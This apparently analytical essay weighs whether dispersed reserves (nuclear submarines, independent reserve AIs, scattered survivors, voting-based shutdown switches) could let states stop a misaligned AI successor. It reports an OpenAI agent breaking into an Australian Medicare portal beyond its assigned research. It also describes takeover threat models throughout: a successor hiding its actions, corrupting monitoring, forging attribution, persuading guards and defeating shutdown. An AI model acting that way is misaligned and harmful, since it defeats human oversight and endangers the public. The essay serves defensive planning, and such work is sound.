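Suppose 20 states hold one reserve each, and the successor has an 80% chance of defeating any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%, and on average four reserves survive. If its chance against each reserve is 99%, it defeats them all about 82% of the time. A success rate near 99% is conceivable for attacks on computers, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Britain's hardest test network in every run it completed, though nobody was defending the network.

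If there is also a 10% chance that a single flaw disables every reserve, the AI's chance of total victory rises from 1% to 11%. Doubling the number of reserves to 40 lowers this only to 10%, whereas halving the chance of the shared flaw lowers it to about 6%.

One surviving reserve may not be enough. If the states need three working reserves to shut the successor down, and it beats each reserve 80% of the time, it wins about 21% of the time even if the reserves share no flaw.

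Uncertainty about the AI's skill has much the same effect as a shared flaw. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have an 80% or a 99% chance of defeating each of 20 reserves. The chance of losing all 20 is about 41%, because a stronger AI is stronger against every reserve at once. A planner who used the average chance of 89.5% for each reserve would put the risk at only about 11%. Adding reserves does little to reduce this risk. Against the stronger AI, the states would need nearly 460 independent reserves to cut its chance of defeating them all to 1%.

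### What the reserves have in common

Reserves in different countries can easily depend on the same supplier. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale traces the supply of AI chips back through a few companies. TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. It relies on advanced chip-printing machines that only ASML makes, and ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for the optics. Twenty states could buy from three different chip designers and still depend on one manufacturer. Pimpale expects America and China each to have a complete chip industry by 2030, which would give the world two separate sources.

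Tests won't necessarily reveal a shared fault. Pimpale describes tampering that makes chips produce occasional errors while they train an AI but behave normally during diagnostic tests, so engineers in twenty countries could run the same checks and all miss the tampering.

Reserve AIs could share weaknesses because their developers collect much of the same text from the internet. If somebody planted misleading material there, models from several companies might become worse at the same subject, and each company might assume that this was a general weakness of AI. Pimpale doubts that this would do much lasting damage, because developers screen their data and later training can correct the errors. But a single blind spot would be enough to make a reserve AI fail if it kept the AI from recognising the kind of sabotage that the successor had chosen.

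A single person could also cause several reserves to fail. According to unconfirmed reports that Pimpale cites, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance spent months in 2024 secretly disrupting colleagues' training runs. The intern also attended meetings about the problem and adjusted the sabotage to evade whatever the others tried. A contractor who serviced several states' reserves would have similar opportunities.

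The successor's help would be the most dangerous thing for the reserves to share, because the successor could weaken them all in the same way. Even an honest AI might make the same mistake in all twenty shutdown programs if every state used it to write them.

In the worst case, an AI that defeats one design defeats every reserve built to that design. What counts then is the number of designs:

| Separate designs among the 20 reserves | AI's chance of total victory if it beats each design 80% of the time | If it beats each design 99% of the time |
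|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 96% |
| 1 | 80% | 99% |

### What independence costs

To be separate, a reserve needs its own hardware and software, people who don't take the successor's advice, and some way to act when nobody can reach the government. Nuclear forces probably come closest. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that states use several communication networks for their nuclear forces, with different frequencies and software, and that some parts may not be digital. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground.

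British missile submarines also carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter for the same situation. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, whereas Pimpale says it passes the decision to officers in a bunker.

Arrangements like these make a reserve harder to disable but also harder to control. Winter-Levy warns that accidents become more likely if states cut back on communication or let more junior officers launch weapons. If twenty governments did both, a successor trying to cause a war between its makers might benefit.

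Isolation also stops a reserve from improving. Pimpale thinks the old software in nuclear command systems almost certainly contains flaws. Much of it isn't connected to the internet, but the Stuxnet worm showed that malicious code can reach isolated computers. The defenders' main advantage is that an attacker can't easily probe such a system without risking detection, and the owners can then fix the flaw. But a computer that accepts no outside files can't receive a repair from another state that has caught the intruder. An isolated AI would also know nothing about recent events unless somebody told it, which would limit its use in detecting what the successor was doing.

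Some states could keep modern, connected reserves to watch the successor, while others kept old, simple, disconnected ones to stop it. The simple reserves would be no good at detecting a plot, but they would be more likely to work if the successor had corrupted everything modern.

### How a second strike works

Nuclear weapons are the most studied dispersed reserve. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green call a second strike secure only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to cause unacceptable damage. The number of weapons a country owns matters less than the number that would survive and could still be ordered into use.

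The major nuclear powers spread their weapons over systems that are vulnerable in different ways, though Britain relies on submarines alone. The locations of missile silos are well known, but destroying one takes an almost direct hit. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground and much harder to destroy in flight. Submarines and the truck-mounted launchers of Russia and China depend on staying hidden.

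An attacker can try to destroy all these weapons before anyone uses them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It can also try to block the launch orders or shoot down the other side's missiles after launch. Each approach can make up for failures in the others. For example, an attacker that delays the orders by an hour has another hour to look for submarines.

### Two to five years to a disarming strike

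Pimpale considers whether AI could make such an attack practical in a mid-2030s scenario where either America or China has a clear lead in AI. The leading AI can do almost all routine office work and most programming, but it isn't necessarily superintelligent. It helps engineers design and produce military equipment far more cheaply. The satellites, sensors and interceptors in the scenario all rely on technology that already exists but costs too much to use on the necessary scale.

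The attack is most likely to succeed in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons aren't hidden. Missiles are in silos, bombers at airfields, mobile launchers in garrisons and many submarines in port. The attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea, but it must strike everything else before the other side's leaders can respond.

Pimpale thinks an attacker would have to combine several kinds of sensor, in space and under water, to find the submarines, because no single invention is likely to reveal them. Much of that work is software, which AI is good at, but making the sensors in large numbers would be harder. Pimpale thinks a country with a big enough AI lead could have a useful system in two to four years. Mobile launchers are easier to find because they are large trucks on roads, and a country could already build the satellites to track them. But defenders could cover roads and put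 out decoys within months.

Some weapons would almost certainly survive, so the outcome would depend on missile defence. The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming the interceptors fail independently and each missile carries one warhead and no decoys. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

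The attacker therefore needs a nearly perfect shield. If 40 missiles survive and the shield stops each one 95% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of stopping all 40. At 99%, it has a 67% chance. Pimpale thinks thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit could plausibly stop a few dozen missiles, though not an intact arsenal. Building them would take three to five years, by Pimpale's estimate. The whole project would take an estimated two to five years after a country gained a sufficient lead in AI.

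Much depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the example of a $1 million missile that only a $10 million interceptor can stop, which makes it cheaper to add missiles than to stop them. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale expects AI to make military equipment only about ten times cheaper. In this example, a tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

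A country that saw the danger coming could build more weapons or keep more of them on alert. It could sabotage the leader's AI before the lead became too large. It could also negotiate a treaty, perhaps one requiring the leader to deposit military technology that its rival would receive if the leader cheated. As a last resort, it could threaten to set off bombs on its own soil that would spread fallout around the world. Pimpale thinks none of these would reliably hold off an opponent that was far enough ahead, and that most of them work best early.

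A misaligned successor would have a harder task than Pimpale's attacker in one way, because it would face nine nuclear-armed states at once. But it might not have to hide its preparations. Pimpale notes that a country could hardly build a huge missile shield in secret, so its rivals would have time to respond. Governments that feared each other's missiles might ask the successor to build a shared shield to protect them all. They might also welcome a network of ocean sensors that would help shipping or climate research. States that want their submarines to remain a reserve would have to keep the successor from building either system.

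### Hiding places that were not hidden

Strategists argued long before modern AI that a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack was less secure than it seemed. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press described how the United States might destroy Russia's whole nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack. Pimpale reports that they counted 799 targets and estimated that the attack would need 2,890 warheads. They assumed that Russia was at a low state of alert, and Pimpale considers several of their other assumptions optimistic. In 2017 they argued that newer missiles were so accurate that much smaller warheads could destroy the same targets. By Pimpale's account, that could reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Lieber and Press repeated their warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

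Long and Green review the record of American intelligence and find that experts repeatedly overestimated how well weapons could be hidden. In the 1950s, most analysts at the research institute RAND believed that the United States didn't know where the Soviet Union's bomber bases were, even though a project called Wringer had supplied the US Air Force with detailed maps. The project interviewed people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war, eventually more than 300,000 of them.

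Analysts later said much the same about submarines. To get within range of America, early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had placed microphones on the seabed. American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. At least three times in 1970 alone, an American submarine collided with the one it was following. Winter-Levy, however, cites underwater collisions as evidence that modern submarines are too quiet to detect one another. Both interpretations could be right, since a crew can know roughly where another submarine is and still run into it.

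Long and Green say they aren't claiming that an American first strike would have worked at any particular time. The United States also had a geographic advantage that no longer applies to missiles with a longer range. But their history is evidence against assuming that a reserve is safe because nobody seems to have found it. The successor could learn where a submarine was and keep that secret for years.

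### Why retaliation might survive anyway

Stefanick (2025) argues that American missile submarines remain extremely difficult to detect. They have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and an enemy hunting them would spend enormous sums with a very uncertain result. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

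Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that AI will help states find weapons, but doubt it will make a disarming attack reliable. The attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment, and it can't rehearse. It can't practise on the enemy's real command networks either, because that might look like the start of a war. The defenders also have cheap countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. They can drive their launchers faster, hang netting over roads or play recordings of submarine noise underwater.

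AI could also make hiding easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that AI may be so useful for deception that it becomes a "fog of war machine" and leaves deterrence intact.

Even a very successful attack could leave many weapons. A summary of the podcast *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* says that if just 5% of Russia's or China's arsenal survived, it could still do vast damage to the United States. China has about 600 warheads, so 5% would be 30.

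Some of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reasons apply only to human attackers. They ask whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. They also note that armed forces are slow to adopt new methods and that the public might not accept a surprise attack. A misaligned successor acting for itself wouldn't have to convince a president or answer to the public. It would still have to search the ocean for submarines, and rehearsing the attack would be no easier.

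The technical obstacles may weaken if AI progress is fast enough. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold, so that by 2040 sensors have advanced by a century's worth of normal progress. The United States is building a new class of twelve missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one went on its first patrol, sensor technology would already be fifty years beyond what its designers expected it to face at the end of its service. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. They particularly worry about a sudden improvement in analysing data that a country already collects, because its rivals would see nothing being built.

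*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to improve its AI and find new ways to retaliate. A state with no advanced AI gains little from that time and eventually loses its power. States that had agreed not to build rivals to the successor would be in much the same position, unless they could keep improving their reserve AIs. Submarines still look like the reserve most likely to survive a successor's first few years, but the case for relying on them weakens each year that the successor improves without any improvement in the submarines.

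### Aiming missiles at software

Second-strike forces are built to hit another country's cities, bases and industry, but a misaligned successor would be running in the holders' own countries. Pimpale notes that many American datacentres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. Firing a nuclear missile at them would make little sense if soldiers could drive to the buildings and cut the cables. The missiles would be more useful against sites that soldiers could not reach, such as a datacentre guarded by the successor's robots.

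Chip factories and large power stations might be better targets, since they are fairly few and take years to replace. Datacentres are less promising. Pimpale thinks bombing them would mainly stop new models from being trained, because running an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. If the successor had copies in 1,000 places and the missiles destroyed 990 of them, ten would remain.

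A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI might accept losing 99% of its side, as long as the enemy was gone and the remaining 1% could rebuild. It could restore lost copies from backups, which no government can do with its citizens. Nuclear deterrence depends on threatening "unacceptable damage", and that threshold could be much higher for an AI. The suggestion is less plausible while the AI depends on human technicians.

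The crews would also need to know whom they were fighting. After a surprise attack, a submarine commander who had lost contact with home would probably suspect a rival state. Pimpale points out that it can be hard to tell who fired a missile from the sea when several countries could have. A successor that attacked one nuclear power and made another look responsible might get the two to use up their reserves on each other.

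The states could prepare for this by giving crews sealed orders for a war against the successor, with a list of its most important sites in every country. Each government would then have to accept that foreign submarines carried plans to bomb its power stations, and add some of those stations to the list itself.

### Eight billion people in many places

People are the most widely dispersed reserve of all. In May 2025 three RAND researchers published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

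They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

Disease was a more plausible threat. An infection that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and the researchers think a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An infection would have to kill about 99.99996% of people to leave fewer than 3,000. They think a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to kill them another way.

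People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team found that releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would have to get the gases made and released without international monitors stopping it.

The team also listed four things an AI would need to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal and gain control of the physical systems that could cause it. It would have to persuade people to help and conceal what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further work. Vermeer calls all of these scenarios "immensely challenging" but thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.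 The study therefore didn't rule out extinction.

A successor that the great powers had put in charge would already have some of what RAND's imaginary AI has to obtain. It might run chemical plants, and people would be used to following its instructions.

### An AI that need not hurry

A group that campaigns on extinction risks replied that RAND had asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. The group argued that an AI would likewise have to kill only enough people to end resistance. Once in control, the AI could kill the rest as slowly as it liked and by any method. The group also saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three familiar dangers RAND had considered.

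Reserves that survive the first attack could still be destroyed in a long search. Suppose 20 hidden settlements survive, and each has a 1% chance per year of being found and destroyed. If their fates are independent, at least one is almost certain to last 100 years, but the chance that any lasts 500 years is only about 12%. More settlements would help, but an AI with no deadline could keep looking, and its methods would presumably improve.

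The Dutch example also shows what reserves are for, however. The Dutch regained their country after five years of full occupation because Britain, Canada, the United States and others hadn't surrendered and still had factories, ships and soldiers. If a successor defeated every state at once, no state would be left to liberate the others.

Surviving is much easier than regaining control. RAND's figure of a few thousand people is for reviving the species, and such a group would need little more than land, food, tools and luck. To defeat an AI that still had its datacentres and factories, survivors would need weapons, some industry, and enough information about the AI to know where to strike. Even 800,000 people would struggle to do this if scattered over every continent in groups of a few hundred.

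The isolation that helps people survive can also make it harder for them to fight back. A settlement is safest if it sends no radio signals, trades with nobody and stays far from anything useful to the AI. But its people can't coordinate an attack with other settlements, and they might not know that those settlements exist. If the settlements began communicating and building weapons, they would become easier to find, and the AI would have a reason to destroy them.

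The survivors would have much better prospects if the first attack had also badly damaged the successor. If the states had destroyed most of its chips and power stations, and it still needed human technicians to replace them, a few well-equipped communities might be able to defeat it. People in a bunker would also have a better chance of restoring human control if another state's submarine had survived.

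## Whether the holders could notice, agree and act in time

A submarine that survives the successor's first attack makes a difference only if somebody uses it. Governments must notice that something is wrong, attribute it to the successor, agree on a response and carry it out while it can still help.

If each of these four steps had an independent 80% chance of going well, the states would complete all of them only about 41% of the time. The successor needs to spoil just one, and governments could spoil any of them without its help:

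| Step | How a more capable AI could stop it | How ordinary politics could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | It hides what it is doing or corrupts the monitoring | Officials ignore warnings about a system that is making their countries rich |
| Attribute | It forges evidence against a rival state | Each government blames the state it already distrusts |
| Agree | It persuades, bribes or threatens one government to hold out | Governments argue about who will pay for a shutdown |
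| Act | It cuts communications or moves copies of itself elsewhere | Nobody has prepared the orders, equipment or legal authority |

### Three months to tell a government

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Emails and text messages later tabled in the Australian parliament show how the delay happened.

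According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics early on 19 June, after failing to get unpublished data from another health agency. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards it puts on public models. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw in the portal on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

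The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. At least 38 of those days came after OpenAI knew, so better detection could not have shortened that part of the delay.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. The Australian government plans to make AI companies report such incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

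The Australian case is only loosely comparable to one involving a misaligned successor, because nobody was on guard against this agent and little was at stake. States that kept reserves against a successor would presumably watch it constantly and have a better way to warn each other than a public inbox. But the Australians didn't have to work out who had attacked them, because OpenAI had records of what its agent had done and admitted responsibility. A successor that controlled its own records could keep that kind of evidence from its overseers.

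### Twenty-six deaths and no suspect

RAND has tested how officials might respond when they don't know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with different players acting as the committee of top officials that advises the US President on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

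In the first round, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. The organisers didn't say who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. These had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

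The players focused on who was responsible because the best response to one attacker would be a terrible response to another. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, America might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, America and China would have to work together at once to lock down their networks.

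Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacentres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They doubted that the government could do much of this quickly. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether anyone could shut them down on a large scale, and private companies owned many of them. Players in all four runs thought it would help to set up a back channel to China before any crisis.

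The organisers made the exercise easier for the players by telling them the truth after a week of game time. A real successor could hide its role for much longer by leaving false clues, and it would know which governments already suspected each other. The states might also have come to rely on it to investigate cyberattacks, in which case it would be investigating its own.

The players all represented one country, too, so Smith and colleagues could show that American officials want different things from China depending on whom they blame, but not whether China would believe them. Four two-hour games also can't show how often real governments would choose badly. They do suggest that states should agree in advance on the measures that make sense against any attacker, since they could start on those while still arguing about blame.

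### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread

Once the states agreed that the successor was responsible, they would still need a way to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. In its scenario, an AI has spread, or soon will, across the world's computers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

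The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, which might be enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, and large datacentres may be well shielded. Each burst produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 bursts, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them.

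Equipment attached to long cables is especially vulnerable because long wires pick up more of the pulse. The attack might therefore wreck the electricity grid while the chips inside a datacentre survived. The AI could lose power, but so would hospitals and water pumps. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, people might end up worse off than the AI. Vermeer also warns that other nuclear powers, unless told beforehand, would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear war and might retaliate.

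States that had jointly built a successor could reduce that last danger by agreeing in advance on who would fire and how to warn the others. They could do much less about the damage to the grid.

The second option, shutting down the internet, is meant to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. One method is to get the largest network companies to withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Another is to shut down the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which are American. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

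The third method is to cut the physical connections. The internet has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some of it.

Without preparation, any of these methods could do great harm to banking, emergency services, industry and the armed forces. People would also have to organise the rest of the fight without the internet. A shutdown would contain the AI, but the AI would keep every machine it already controlled.

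Vermeer's last option is to send specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and occupy their processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. The other type would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. Both would damage infrastructure less than the first two options, though vermin would also take computing power that people needed. An off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI could exploit it.

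The hunter has a worse problem, because it may lose to an unrestricted opponent if its makers restrict it heavily to keep it under control, and may become a second rogue AI if they don't. Vermeer thinks the hunter might still win because its makers could give it whole datacentres, whereas a rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. A joint successor would remove that advantage, since the states would already have given it datacentres.

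Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. The paper concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore concentrate on preventing such a spread and on planning together before a crisis.

This suggests poor prospects for states that discover the problem late. It is weaker evidence about their chances early on, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to datacentres. The makers of a joint successor would try these first. Governments can act quickly when a measure is local and causes fairly little disruption. In October 2026, Australian authorities took several government websites offline and urgently patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, Information Age reported.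 Shutting down a system that ran half the economy would be a much harder decision.

### One key or ten

The states would also have to settle who can order an attack on the successor. Suppose ten states each hold a reserve that they can use alone, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of using it wrongly, through a false alarm or on a pretext. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Over five years, it rises to about 92%.

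Requiring all ten governments to agree would make a false trigger almost impossible, but the successor could then block a justified one by persuading a single government to refuse. If each government independently had a 70% chance of voting to act in a real attack, all ten would do so only about 3% of the time.

Rules between these extremes look much better:

| States that must agree | Chance of a false trigger each year | Chance of acting in a real attack | States the AI must win over to block action |
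|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Almost 100% | 10 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 99.8% | 8 |
| 5 | Less than 0.01% | 95% | 6 |
| 10 | Practically zero | 3% | 1 |

Requiring any three of the ten seems close to ideal, but these figures depend on the governments deciding independently. A forged warning might fool all of them. If there were a 1% chance each year of a false alarm that convinced everybody, no voting rule could bring the risk below 1%. The same problem arises in a real attack if all ten governments get their intelligence from the successor, because they then have something closer to one vote than ten.

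A voting rule also binds the states only if using the reserve physically requires several keys. The states could build a switch for the successor's power supply that works only when three governments operate it together, but they could not easily stop a nuclear-armed state from firing its own missiles.

It would therefore make sense to have different rules for different reserves. Each state could have the right to disconnect datacentres on its own soil for a few days, because other states could recover from a mistake. Using an electromagnetic pulse would need many votes. However, a government could abuse a right it can exercise so easily. If it were losing a trade dispute, for example, it might falsely claim to have found a safety problem in a datacentre on its soil that ran its neighbour's ports. The treaty could make governments pay for the disruption caused by false alarms, but this would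 also discourage those with genuine suspicions from acting.

The states could instead make shutdown the default. The successor's datacentres would run only while at least eight of the ten governments kept renewing their permission, so any three could stop them by doing nothing. The AI would still have to keep eight governments on its side, as in the table, but cutting their communications would no longer help it, because silence would count as a refusal. But an ordinary network failure could also switch off a system that hospitals relied on.

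Whatever the rule, the states would have to agree on what counts as grounds for using it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues that rival states planning to sabotage each other's AI projects would have no obvious threshold for when to strike. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps spread unevenly across different fields. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side anxiously studying the other.

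The states behind a joint successor would also face the opposite danger, because an AI might gain power in small steps without ever committing an act the treaty forbids. The treaty could therefore also require governments to decide every year whether to continue. They would then at least discuss the question before an emergency, though they would probably vote to continue if the successor had behaved well all year.

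### Preparing society for a shutdown

A government would be more willing to switch off the successor if the country's hospitals could run without it for a month. Such preparations would make a false alarm less harmful and a threat to switch it off more credible.

Players in RAND's exercise asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a detailed response plan before any crisis. Some also wanted communications that a rogue AI couldn't have compromised. In two of the runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

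Other RAND researchers have proposed broader programmes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, assumes that AI accidents will be normal and identifies ways for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and governments to become more resilient. Mazarr would combine resilience with better intelligence about AI, promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI projects, and enough investment to keep either side from falling far behind. The resilience measures include stronger cybersecurity, training for the public and practice at running essential services in a reduced form.

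In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) drew on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They are mainly concerned with a race between states to build AI of roughly human level or beyond, in which each state expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making America's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter American adversaries' new military uses of AI. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster during the race and keep future leaders' options open, not to win the race or slow it down.

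An anonymous online critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), generally praises the plan but argues that riding out the transition may only postpone defeat if AI improves itself faster than people can adapt. It also questions whether the plan would be cheap, since backups, dispersed sites and new government agencies all cost money. The first objection is the more serious one for states facing a successor. If they prepare once and then stop, their preparations lose value, as a frozen reserve AI does. But a month's supply of food and a hand-operated water pump don't become obsolete when an AI gets cleverer, at least while the AI isn't physically attacking them.

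Persuasion is harder to prepare for. Some researchers suggest requiring several people to act together to bypass an important security control. If an AI had an independent 30% chance of persuading each of four guards, it would persuade all four less than 1% of the time. Sceptics reply that governments would have to do this for vast numbers of power stations, laboratories, weapons stores and water systems, and that an AI could kill a small part of the population to frighten everyone else into obeying. The same arrangement would work against the states if all four people had to agree to use a shutdown switch, because the AI would then need to persuade only one of them to refuse.

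Hardening AI infrastructure could even protect the successor, because every hidden datacentre and backup power supply would make it harder to switch off if it turned out to be the enemy. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend AI infrastructure so that no enemy can destroy it in a surprise attack. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI industry more resilient. These are reasonable aims for a country that trusts its own AI and fears its rivals.

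States with a joint successor could harden hospitals, farms and water systems while leaving the successor's own datacentres few in number, easy to find and dependent on outside power. This would also make the datacentres easier for terrorists and hostile governments to attack, so the states would have to guard them with people who didn't take orders from the successor.
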